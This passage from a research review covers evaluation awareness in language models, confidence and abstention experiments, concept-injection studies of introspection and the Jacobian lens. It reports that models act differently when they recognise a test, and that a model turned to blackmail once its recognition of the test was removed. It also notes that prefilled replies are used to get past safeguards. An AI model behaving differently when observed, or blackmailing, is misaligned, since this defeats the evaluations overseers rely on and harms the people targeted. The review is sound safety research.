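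Donnelly and colleagues' label may miss some cases of recognition. Even when the system prompt announced an evaluation, the sign appeared in only 6.3% of AgentHarm runs. The model may have recognized the evaluation but failed to follow its rule on long tasks. Some of the detection methods' apparent failures could therefore be errors in the label. Researchers can't yet reliably tell which individual runs involved silent recognition.

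### Why the results conflict

Differences between models explain some of the conflict. In Knecht and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety, and Zhuang and Aranguri found a clear effect in the same model. Jonnalagadda's evaluation prompt made Qwen3-235B refuse more and Opus 4.7 refuse less. An average over several models can be near zero even when some of them react strongly.

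But both studies tested Kimi K2.5, so the choice of model can't explain why their results for it conflict. Knecht and colleagues, who tested eight models, found that inserted remarks hardly changed Kimi K2.5's safety scores, whereas Aranguri and Bloom found that the model's own remarks led it to refuse.

The benchmark is a likely reason. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge that their models seldom gave unsafe or misaligned answers in the first place, so a remark could not make them much safer. FORTRESS requests are better suited to detecting an effect because models comply with many of them. In Zhuang and Aranguri's selection, Qwen3-32B refused only 44.7% of the time. That selection also favoured requests that prompted many remarks, so its results probably overstate the effect of remarks across all harmful requests.

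The edits also differed. Knecht and colleagues inserted a few sentences that were not tailored to the request. Aranguri and Bloom used remarks that the model had written itself, which fitted the surrounding reasoning and may have specified what the user was testing. As in the blackmail experiments, a model may ignore an inserted sentence but act on one of its own. Even so, comparing continuations from before and after a remark understates its effect if the model soon makes the remark again, as Qwen3-32B did.

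The remaining difference is that editing the trace changes the text but not the model's internal state. The model's activations over the original request stay the same, so a model that has recognized a test can still act on that recognition, even if the trace only implies it or leaves it out. If such an edit has no effect on the decision, that is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that removing the recognition led to blackmail. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions to reflect from the system prompt eliminated evaluation awareness in similar scenarios, even in capable models. The blackmail prompt tells the model to consider what its situation implies, so it may encourage both the remark and the recognition that Anthropic later removed.

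## Confidence and the choice to abstain

Confidence is easier to study than silent recognition of a test, because researchers can measure an internal signal, the model's stated rating, and the decision that follows, which is usually whether to answer a question or abstain.

There is good evidence that an internal confidence signal influences a model's decision to answer or abstain, and that the model's stated confidence rating is based on that signal. Neither finding shows that writing the rating affects the decision, and researchers have barely tested whether it does.

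### An experiment in four phases

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) is one of three related studies led by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind. It covered GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, and one model each from DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

In Phase 1, the models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, then rescaled it to match how often the model was right on other questions. They call the rescaled probability calibrated confidence. In a separate run, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

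Phase 2 added a fifth option, which was to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the researchers described its choices with the curve

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T - C}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

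where $C$ is the calibrated confidence from Phase 1, $T$ is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, $T$ was about 77% and $\tau$ about 20 points. On that curve, the model abstains on about 79% of questions at 50% confidence and still on about 34% at 90% confidence, so the "threshold" is the middle of a gentle slope.

The researchers compared confidence with three other predictors of abstention: the question's difficulty, its topic, and how easily a search could find relevant knowledge. When one statistical model included all four, a one-standard-deviation change in confidence had about ten times the effect of a similar change in any other predictor. But the other predictors were weak, and confidence was far from a complete explanation. Confidence alone scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no better than using the average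 abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

The 77% figure is not typical of language models either. The four models' abstention rates in Phase 2 ranged from 27% to 82%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which studied when models act on their own judgment and when they escalate, found that the implicit thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points.

In Phase 3, the researchers tested causation in Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They steered the model at the last token before its answer, using 500 questions that were not used to find the steering direction. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. The rate changed steadily with steering strength, and general damage to the network would be unlikely to raise abstention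 in one direction and lower it in the other.

Steering hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. When the model answered only a third of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93% of them. Its abstentions therefore did little to separate the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right.

In Phase 4, the researchers told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models had to estimate their confidence silently and output only a choice. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence affected whether it abstained about as much as the threshold did. But it was much more cautious than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below that, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about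 46%.

The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's Phase 4 results therefore show that it can apply a threshold rule when the prompt is suitably worded, but not that it normally does.

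### What the mediation analysis holds fixed

The researchers also considered two ways steering could have changed Gemma's choices. It could have shifted probability from the abstention option to the real answers, or it could have changed the rule by which a given level of confidence leads to abstention. They attributed 67.1% of the total effect to the shift in confidence and 26.2% to the change of rule.

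Let $C$ now be the highest calibrated probability among the four real answers, and $A$ the probability of the abstention option. The measure of the confidence shift is

$$M = (C - A)_{\text{steered}} - (C - A)_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

A regression then estimated how abstention varied with $M$ while holding steering strength and the change of rule constant. This control was statistical, and the researchers never steered the model while forcing its confidence to stay the same. The result therefore depends on the assumption that steering changed nothing else that affected both $M$ and the choice.

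A more serious problem is that $M$ is almost a measure of the decision itself. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when $A$ was larger than $C$, and the unsteered gap and $M$ together determine whether that happened. Almost any direction that changed abstention would therefore have appeared to work through "confidence" on this measure.

The percentages also aren't shares of a whole, because the separate effects don't add up to the total effect. The estimated effects were −0.55 through confidence, −0.22 through the rule and −0.32 directly, which sum to −1.09, while the total effect was −0.82. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the curved relationship in their statistical model. The direct effect was 39% of the total, not the 6.7% left after subtracting the two routes.

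None of this undermines the steering result, but it matters how the researchers found the direction. They compared questions where $C$ was far above $A$ with questions where the two were close, in runs that offered the option to abstain. In the second group, the chosen answer had an average probability of 29% and abstention had 27%. The direction may therefore encode how close the model was to abstaining as much as its confidence in its answer.

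*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* gives better evidence on this point. It identifies directions in the model's activations that tracked how uncertain its answer probabilities were on factual multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to other datasets, to the model's stated confidence and to delegation, where the model passes on a question instead of answering it. Steering the model along these directions also shifted delegation. This makes it more likely that the decision to delegate depends on uncertainty about the answer, and not just on a leaning towards one option.

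Ablating the directions had weaker and more selective effects than steering along them. The researchers conclude that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary, which fits with the model having other ways to reach the same choice.

### How a model produces its rating

A model could work out a confidence rating only when someone asks for one, or it could form a judgment while answering and retrieve it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for retrieval, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt showed a question, the model's answer, a line break and then the request for a rating. The activation at the line break can't contain anything from the request, because the request comes later.

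Steering at the line break nevertheless changed the rating, while steering at the next token didn't. The effect was strongest in layers 21–25. Steering where the model wrote its rating worked best in layers 30–35, so the information appears to move from the line break to the rating.

The researchers tested whether the activation at the line break carries more than the differences in content between confident and unconfident answers. They replaced the activation in a high-confidence case with one from a low-confidence case, leaving the question and answer unchanged, and the confidence rating fell. Swaps between two high-confidence cases caused only the disruption that any swap causes. In another test, they scrambled the model's representation of its answer and then restored the activation at the line break. This recovered only part of the original rating, so the line break isn't the rating's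 only source.

The stored state also explained much of the variation in ratings that token probabilities didn't explain. Stated confidence and probability-based confidence are therefore different measurements. In the four-phase experiment, their correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse than probability-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet in all four models it improved the prediction of abstention even after the researchers accounted for calibrated confidence.

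The written rating can't have caused that result, because the models gave their ratings in a separate run and the abstention prompt didn't include them. If a rating predicts a choice the model made without that rating in its prompt, the two must share a cause, such as an internal state that forms whenever the model considers that question.

### Stated confidence and readiness to commit

If stated confidence were mainly an estimate of correctness, it should predict abstention only about as well as it predicts errors. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this prediction in eight models, four of which reasoned in writing first. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate call. Later it saw the answer again, without the rating, and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain.

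Kumaran measured how much better a signal predicted the choice than it predicted correctness:

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The gap averaged 0.16 for stated confidence across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The average gap for calibrated token probabilities was indistinguishable from zero.

Such a gap could appear even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If the model abstained whenever that estimate fell below a cut-off, the estimate would predict the choice to abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each signal that the other could explain, and tested what was left. The table gives typical results for the models that didn't reason in writing. A value of 0.5 is chance.

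| What remains of the signal | AUC for the later choice | AUC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, minus what token probability explains | about 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, minus what stated confidence explains | 0.63 | 0.69 |

What remained of the stated confidence still predicted what the model would do, but no longer predicted whether it was right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar result from replacing a model's wrong answers with true ones. The stated confidence rating depended on the answer the model had committed to, but depended little on whether that answer was correct.

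The remainder in Kumaran's analysis could also be random error in the model's estimate of its chance of being right. If the rating and the later choice both draw on that estimate, the error would predict the choice but not correctness, as the remainder did. Whether the remainder is a distinct readiness to commit or only shared error, it suggests that the rating and the choice have a common source.

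The comparison may also favour stated confidence. The model gave its rating and made its choice after reading nearly the same reminder of its previous answer, while the token probabilities came from when it gave that answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) points out that the probability of an answer depends on the text before it, so comparisons between the two kinds of confidence depend on how researchers measure each one. Token probabilities are an especially poor benchmark for models that reason in writing, because the model is often almost certain of the next token by the time it states an answer.

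Kumaran then probed Gemma 4 31B's activations immediately after its answer, using a prompt that hadn't mentioned abstaining. A probe there predicted the later choice with an AUC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the probe for the choice had reached an AUC of 0.68, so most of the information about the choice appeared between that point and the end of the answer.

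A probe can't show whether the model had already decided to abstain. The model may instead have held some information, such as a sense that a name was unfamiliar, that led it to abstain only once it had the option.

To test whether the model used the information, Kumaran turned to steering. One direction, $w_{\text{stated}}$, separated answers that the model had rated highly from those it had rated poorly. Another, $w_{\text{prob}}$, did the same for token probabilities. Removing their overlap leaves a direction specific to stated confidence:

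$$w_{\text{stated}}^{\perp} = w_{\text{stated}} - (w_{\text{stated}} \cdot \hat{w}_{\text{prob}})\,\hat{w}_{\text{prob}},$$

where $\hat{w}_{\text{prob}}$ is $w_{\text{prob}}$ scaled to length one. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence along this direction raised abstention. Pushing it the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained to begin with. The direction specific to token probability shifted abstention too, so the decision appears to draw on both.

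Both directions came from runs that offered no chance to abstain, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment. However, the result comes from one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were so similar (cosine of about 0.80) that Kumaran didn't try to separate them.

Kumaran therefore calls stated confidence a readout of "commit-readiness". On this account, answering leaves the model in a state that makes it more or less ready to stand by its answer. The rating expresses part of that state, and the later choice also depends on that state. Kumaran explicitly doesn't claim that the rating causes the choice. In the terms used for other reports, the two have a shared cause.

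Training results fit this account. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on choices between answering and delegating. Its stated confidence then followed the uncertainty in its answers more closely, although the training had included no confidence ratings. Teaching the model to base its choices on its uncertainty seems to have improved its stated confidence as well.

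### Stating doubt and answering anyway

A model can draw on its confidence and still make poor use of it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence $c$ should answer only if

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

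With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, at least 99%. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalties were extreme. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged 51% under penalties of 10 or more, but its choices matched this rule only 19% of the time. Software that applied the rule to the model's own confidence ratings would have improved its score from −0.69 to almost zero, after adjusting for the size of the penalty.

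Wang and colleagues also instructed models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain, but this made almost no difference. The result seems to conflict with Phase 4 of the earlier experiment, but models in that experiment received the threshold directly, while here they had to derive it from a penalty. The prompt's wording also matters, as Gemma's response to the first threshold prompt showed. Confidence can also influence which questions a model abstains on even if the model abstains far too rarely overall.

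*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* tested how closely models' choices follow their knowledge, without asking for self-reports. In its Delegate Game, a model tried to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate. The correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly in an earlier test was never above 0.32. Some of that correlation may come from surface cues such as the question's length. The models are now old, but the modest correlation is consistent with Kumaran's finding that the decision follows readiness to commit more closely than whether the answer is correct.

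### Changing the words

Most experiments on stated confidence change the model's internal state and measure the effect on the confidence rating. For example, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering raises or lowers a model's stated confidence almost in proportion to the steering strength. This shows that the internal state affects the rating, but not whether the rating affects the model's decision to answer or abstain.

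*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) comes a little closer to testing whether self-reports affect decisions. Models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 along with their answers, then faced arguments against those answers. In people, repeatedly expressing an attitude tends to make it harder to change, but asking for ratings made the models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 pairings of model and dataset. Qwen 2.5-72B became less resistant to persuasion in every comparison, by 6 to 25 percentage points.

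Adding a confidence report to a conversation can change the model's later decisions. But the researchers didn't alter the rating itself, for example by replacing a 2 with a 4, so the experiment can't show that its value matters. Asking for a rating may have been enough to suggest to the model that its answer was open to doubt.

*Nudgeability* (2026) comes closest to testing whether the content of a report affects a decision. It studied reasoning models that could answer a question themselves or hand it to a tool. The researchers cut the reasoning trace, inserted a first-person sentence expressing confidence or doubt, and let the model continue. They found that the models follow these sentences without tracking their own competence, so the text took part in the decision, at least in these edited runs.

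As a control, they inserted a neutral sentence unrelated to confidence in some runs. Across 18 experiments, it typically changed delegation by less than one percentage point. But when Qwen3-32B answered yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA benchmark, the neutral sentence cut delegation by 31.4 points, more than the confident sentence did. If the researchers had compared the confident sentence only with an unedited trace, they would have attributed the effect to its meaning, when almost any sentence might have had that effect. They therefore measured the difference between the effects of the confident and doubtful sentences, since both involve an insertion.

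An edited rating would probably matter most when the model was close to undecided. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence into an agent's reasoning that asserted a different move was correct. The sentence redirected the agent less when its current choice was more probable (a correlation of −0.42). Much of this correlation arose because agents are more settled later in their reasoning, and it fell to −0.18 after accounting for position in the reasoning.

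None of these experiments changes a numerical rating and then measures abstention. Kumaran's design could do this if the choice prompt included the model's own rating in some runs and a different rating in others, with and without steering. So far, there is evidence that a sentence about confidence can affect a decision, but no comparable evidence for a numerical rating a model gives when asked how sure it is.

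### Reports such as "I'm uncertain"

Szeider argues that statements like "I'm uncertain" may reflect what the context leads a model to say. Szeider is extrapolating from the experiment in which models rated their strain before and after using a sham reset tool. That experiment didn't measure uncertainty, so the claim about confidence is a prediction.

The controls make this interpretation reasonable. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell by 1.48 points after it used the reset tool and didn't change after a neutral status check. Across the four models, the tool's description was enough to produce the effect, even when the tool's response was neutral. Szeider also told the models to ignore such language and report only on task progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings after using the tool, while Opus 4.5 stopped using it.

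Szeider suggests testing confidence in the same way, for instance with a tool described as boosting confidence that actually does nothing. If the stated rating rose, giving the model the option to abstain could help show whether its internal state had changed too. The steering results imply that a real change should make the model abstain less often, even if it never writes a rating down.

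## Reports of concepts placed inside the model

Szeider's experiment couldn't show whether the models' internal states had changed along with their ratings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem by changing the state first and then asking the model about it. Lindsey added the representation of a known concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it. This technique, called concept injection, is a form of steering and, unlike Thought Injection, leaves the text unchanged.

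An internal state can influence a decision through a report only if the report depends on that state. Concept injection tests this dependence directly.

### Making and adding a concept vector

Lindsey chose 50 random words, gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by each word, and recorded the activation just before the reply. Subtracting the average activation for other words leaves a vector for the concept:

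$$v_c = a(c) - \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} a(w),$$

where $a(c)$ is the activation for the word $c$ and $W$ is the set of other words. The subtraction removes what all the prompts share, such as the request to talk about something. Researchers can also inject concepts along directions in J-space, the set of internal representations that stand for words a model is disposed to say.

Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before it named the concept. Without this rule, the injection could have made the model talk about bread, and the model could then have worked out the answer from its own words.

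Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. A "yes" is therefore much more informative than a "no". If half of all trials contain an injection, and the model answers "no" on 80% of those and never raises a false alarm, then a "no" lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

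The injected vectors didn't increase affirmative answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias toward "yes". To test whether the model claimed a detection to give itself a reason to talk about bread, Lindsey let it talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections. The rest of a successful report may be invented. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", which nothing in the experiment confirms.

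### The four criteria

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The first, accuracy, requires the report to describe the model's state correctly. A model can meet it from memory, for instance by repeating what it learned in training about its own architecture. The second, grounding, requires that the report would have differed if the state had differed.

The third criterion is internality, meaning that the state's influence on the report must not pass through the model's own output. A steered model fails this criterion if it writes three sentences about bread, rereads them and concludes that it is thinking about bread.

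The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. It requires the model to register internally that it is in a state before reporting that state. If researchers stimulate neurons that promote the word "love", a model may complete the phrase "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything about itself. Lindsey doesn't directly show that models meet this criterion. The detection question provides indirect evidence, because a tendency to say "bread" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes".

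None of the four criteria requires the model to use the state in a decision. A model could meet all of them even if the injected concept affected only its answer to a question about that concept. The internal confidence signal could also influence whether a model abstains even if the model could not describe the signal. Lindsey discusses a definition of introspection by Kammerer and Frankish that does require a system's representation of its own states to be available to control its behaviour.

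### A word the model did not choose

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing a decision. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

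Lindsey then reran the conversation with the vector for "bread" injected into the activations before the forced word. Opus 4.1 became more willing to accept the word as its own. In one run, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, then backed away from the reason because it was so strange.

A model could judge whether it meant a word in two ways. It could reread the sentence and work out afresh what it would have said, or it could use activations from the earlier turn, which carry information about what it was about to say. The text was identical with and without the injection, so working only from the text would have given the same answer both times. The answers differed, which shows that the model used its earlier activations.

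Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Lindsey compared injecting the matching concept with injecting a random concept or none. The model disavowed the forced word least often when the matching concept was injected. Injecting it during the later question had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the forced word. The result fits earlier evidence that Llama-3.1-70B checks inserted text against a stored intention.

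In this experiment, the earlier state takes part in the model's choice to accept or disown the word, without the model first describing that state. If the model says it meant the word, that statement is false, because Lindsey supplied both the word and the evidence for it.

It is less clear that the state represents an intention. Injecting "bread" while the model reads a sentence could make the sentence itself seem related to bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable word to say. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but this shows only that the model kept the wording. Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network, earlier than in the detection experiment, so Lindsey infers that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

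The choice is also only a statement about the model, and Lindsey didn't test whether the model would act on it, for instance by replacing the word. Acting on it could matter in practice because people sometimes write the start of a model's reply to get around its safeguards, and a model that recognized that it hadn't written the text could refuse to continue it.

### Introspection or anomaly detection

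The dispute over these results is partly about the word "introspection" and partly about what the models detect. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that even for humans, some scholars tie introspection closely to consciousness while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that evidence of introspection must meet two conditions. The model's report must depend on internal information that isn't available from the input (privileged access), and it must come from a representation about another internal representation (second-order computation). By analogy, any program uses the values in its memory, but only some can also describe those values and act on the descriptions.

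Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict each sentence's group. Singh and colleagues found that a probe given only the input words' initial representations, before the network's layers had processed them, did at least as well as the model. The model could therefore have succeeded by learning a pattern in the sentences.

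Concept injection meets the first condition by design, but a model could pass the detection test just by detecting that something is unusual. To check this, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt contained lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. When the only options were "injected" and "not injected", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of trials that had one, 48.5% of trials with these prompts, and none of the ordinary trials, which had neither.

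That comparison is somewhat unfair because the model could not answer that the prompt was the cause. Singh and colleagues therefore also offered this as a third option. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers under one wording of the question. Less than 1% of the replies in each row were invalid.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
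| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model named the prompt as the cause almost as often as it named the injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that its reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity. The table gives slight evidence against the strongest version of that claim, since the model reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after the obsessive prompt. But results varied widely between concepts, and with another wording the model performed near chance.

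This criticism applies to Lindsey's fourth criterion but doesn't undermine grounding, because a report that depends on an anomaly in the activations still depends on the activations. It is also weaker against the forced-word experiment, in which the injected concept had to match the word, because a general alarm would be more likely to make a model disown a strange word than accept it. A mechanism simpler than introspection, such as a check of whether a word fits the model's earlier prediction, could still explain that result.

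Some findings cast doubt on whether models know what they have detected. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models could often detect an injection without identifying the concept, and tended to guess common words. In Lindsey's data, injecting random vectors sometimes led a model to report an injected thought, but the words it named followed no clear pattern.

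Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of this research and reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also examined how far models deny mental states because of the identity they learned in training. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that factors other than introspection explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. Outsiders can't inspect the most promising models, so Shiller argues that the companies that own them must show that those models are different. This applies to Opus 4.1, which had one of the strongest forced-word effects.

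### Gates and routers

Tracing how an injection leads to a report can help resolve this dispute, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did this in Gemma 3 27B. Some internal features, which the paper calls evidence carriers, respond to injections in many directions. They suppress other features, called gates, that otherwise make the model answer "no". The model identifies the concept through largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

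The model's detection of injected concepts looks a lot like anomaly detection, though a fairly elaborate kind. For pairs of easily detected concepts, the vector from one to the other and its reverse both triggered a detection in 23.3% of cases, which couldn't happen if detection depended on a single direction for "yes".

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models a harder task. Each prompt contained ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model had to answer with the affected word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written.

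| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The success rates are higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. Accuracy in runs without an injection also depended on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama wrongly named a position in about 87% of these runs.

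Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are components that carry information between positions in the text. They found that a set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affected whether the model named any position. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with outputs from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. Doing the reverse made it report injections that hadn't happened.

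One or two router heads in a later layer affected which position the model named. Redirecting their attention to a different word made that word's label the most common answer. The researchers also combined gate outputs from a run with an injection at one word with router outputs from a run with an injection at another, and the model usually named the position from the router run. But when the gate outputs came from a run without an injection, the model named positions less often, even if the router heads supplied a location.

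A model couldn't have located the injection if it could detect only that something was wrong somewhere. Random vectors of the same length didn't produce the same result, so the size of the disturbance isn't enough to explain it. Putting the concept word in the list without an injection didn't lead models to name its position reliably either. This control is weaker than the obsessive prompt, however, because one ordinary word in a list of words is hardly an anomaly.

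Zou and colleagues think anomaly detection can also count as introspective access, if the model's report of an internal change is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of that change. Singh and colleagues would still ask whether the heads represent a state as the model's own or merely pass on a signal that triggers certain words. One kind of evidence they list for the stronger interpretation is that later processes use the signal for something else, such as expressing more doubt or controlling behaviour. The gate and router experiments measure only the heads' effects on the report, so they don't provide this evidence.

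### Detections that the output denies

A model can also carry a signal of an injection while denying that there was one. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation, with the text of both sides fixed. They stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only through the stored activations from the first turn.

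When the model had no background information, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier activations and summarized Lindsey's findings. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. A signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60 and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The model's "no" was therefore a poor record of its internal state.

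Training probably contributes to such denials. In the Gemma study, removing the internal direction associated with refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that models learn to deny having thoughts when developers train them to refuse certain requests. But later training also makes accurate reports possible. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

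Part of the Qwen result may reflect general uncertainty. Injections also changed the model's answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts, these answers shifted more than the answers about injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the model could also pick the injected concept from a list of nine, which uncertainty alone can't explain. With the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, though it never identified "cats" or "bread". So the model kept information about the concept after the injection stopped. This doesn't show that the model recognized the concept as injected, since a leftover tendency to say "death" would also lead it to choose that option.

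The wording of the prompt had large and inconsistent effects. Qwen did about as well when the researchers told it, falsely, that they had changed its weights instead of its activations. The informative document helped Qwen but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Examples in the prompt can also distort reports. Konrad, in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, altered emotion-like states in three open models and gave them example answers that belonged to a different intervention. The models' reports shifted towards those examples, but less when the prompt explicitly tied the report to the actual intervention. Konrad therefore recommends keeping the intervention fixed while changing the prompt, to check whether the report still follows the state.

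## Unspoken concepts that a model could put into words

Most concept-injection experiments leave open whether a model uses the state it reports when it makes decisions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic first searched for the internal representations that a Claude model could put into words, whether or not it did so. They then altered those representations and checked which of the model's answers changed.

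The idea came from research on consciousness. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block introduced the term "access consciousness" for mental states that are available for reasoning and for the control of speech and action. This is separate from subjective experience, on which the paper takes no position. Global workspace theory tries to explain this kind of access. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache's 2026 commentary on the paper, traces the theory to Bernard Baars. The theory holds that the brain contains many specialized systems that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, from which all these systems can read it. People can report what is in the workspace because speech is one of these systems, and planning and reasoning use the workspace too. If a language model has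 something similar, the states it can report are also the ones it reasons with, and its reports and decisions will often have a shared cause.

### The Jacobian lens

At each position in the text, a model's layers read from and add to one running vector, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, to score every token in its vocabulary. An activation in a middle layer can't be translated into words so directly, because the later layers still have to transform it.

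The Jacobian lens estimates what those later layers would do. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Gurnee and colleagues run the model on a text and calculate how a tiny change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would change the final vector, either at the same position or at a later one, $t'$. The answer is a matrix of partial derivatives, known as a Jacobian. They average these matrices over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts:

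$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read a new activation, they multiply it by this average matrix, rescale the result and apply the model's own $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

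The averaging matters because a concept's effect on the output depends on the text. In a question about legs, a representation of a spider makes "8" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated texts, these specific effects should mostly cancel out, leaving the representation's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

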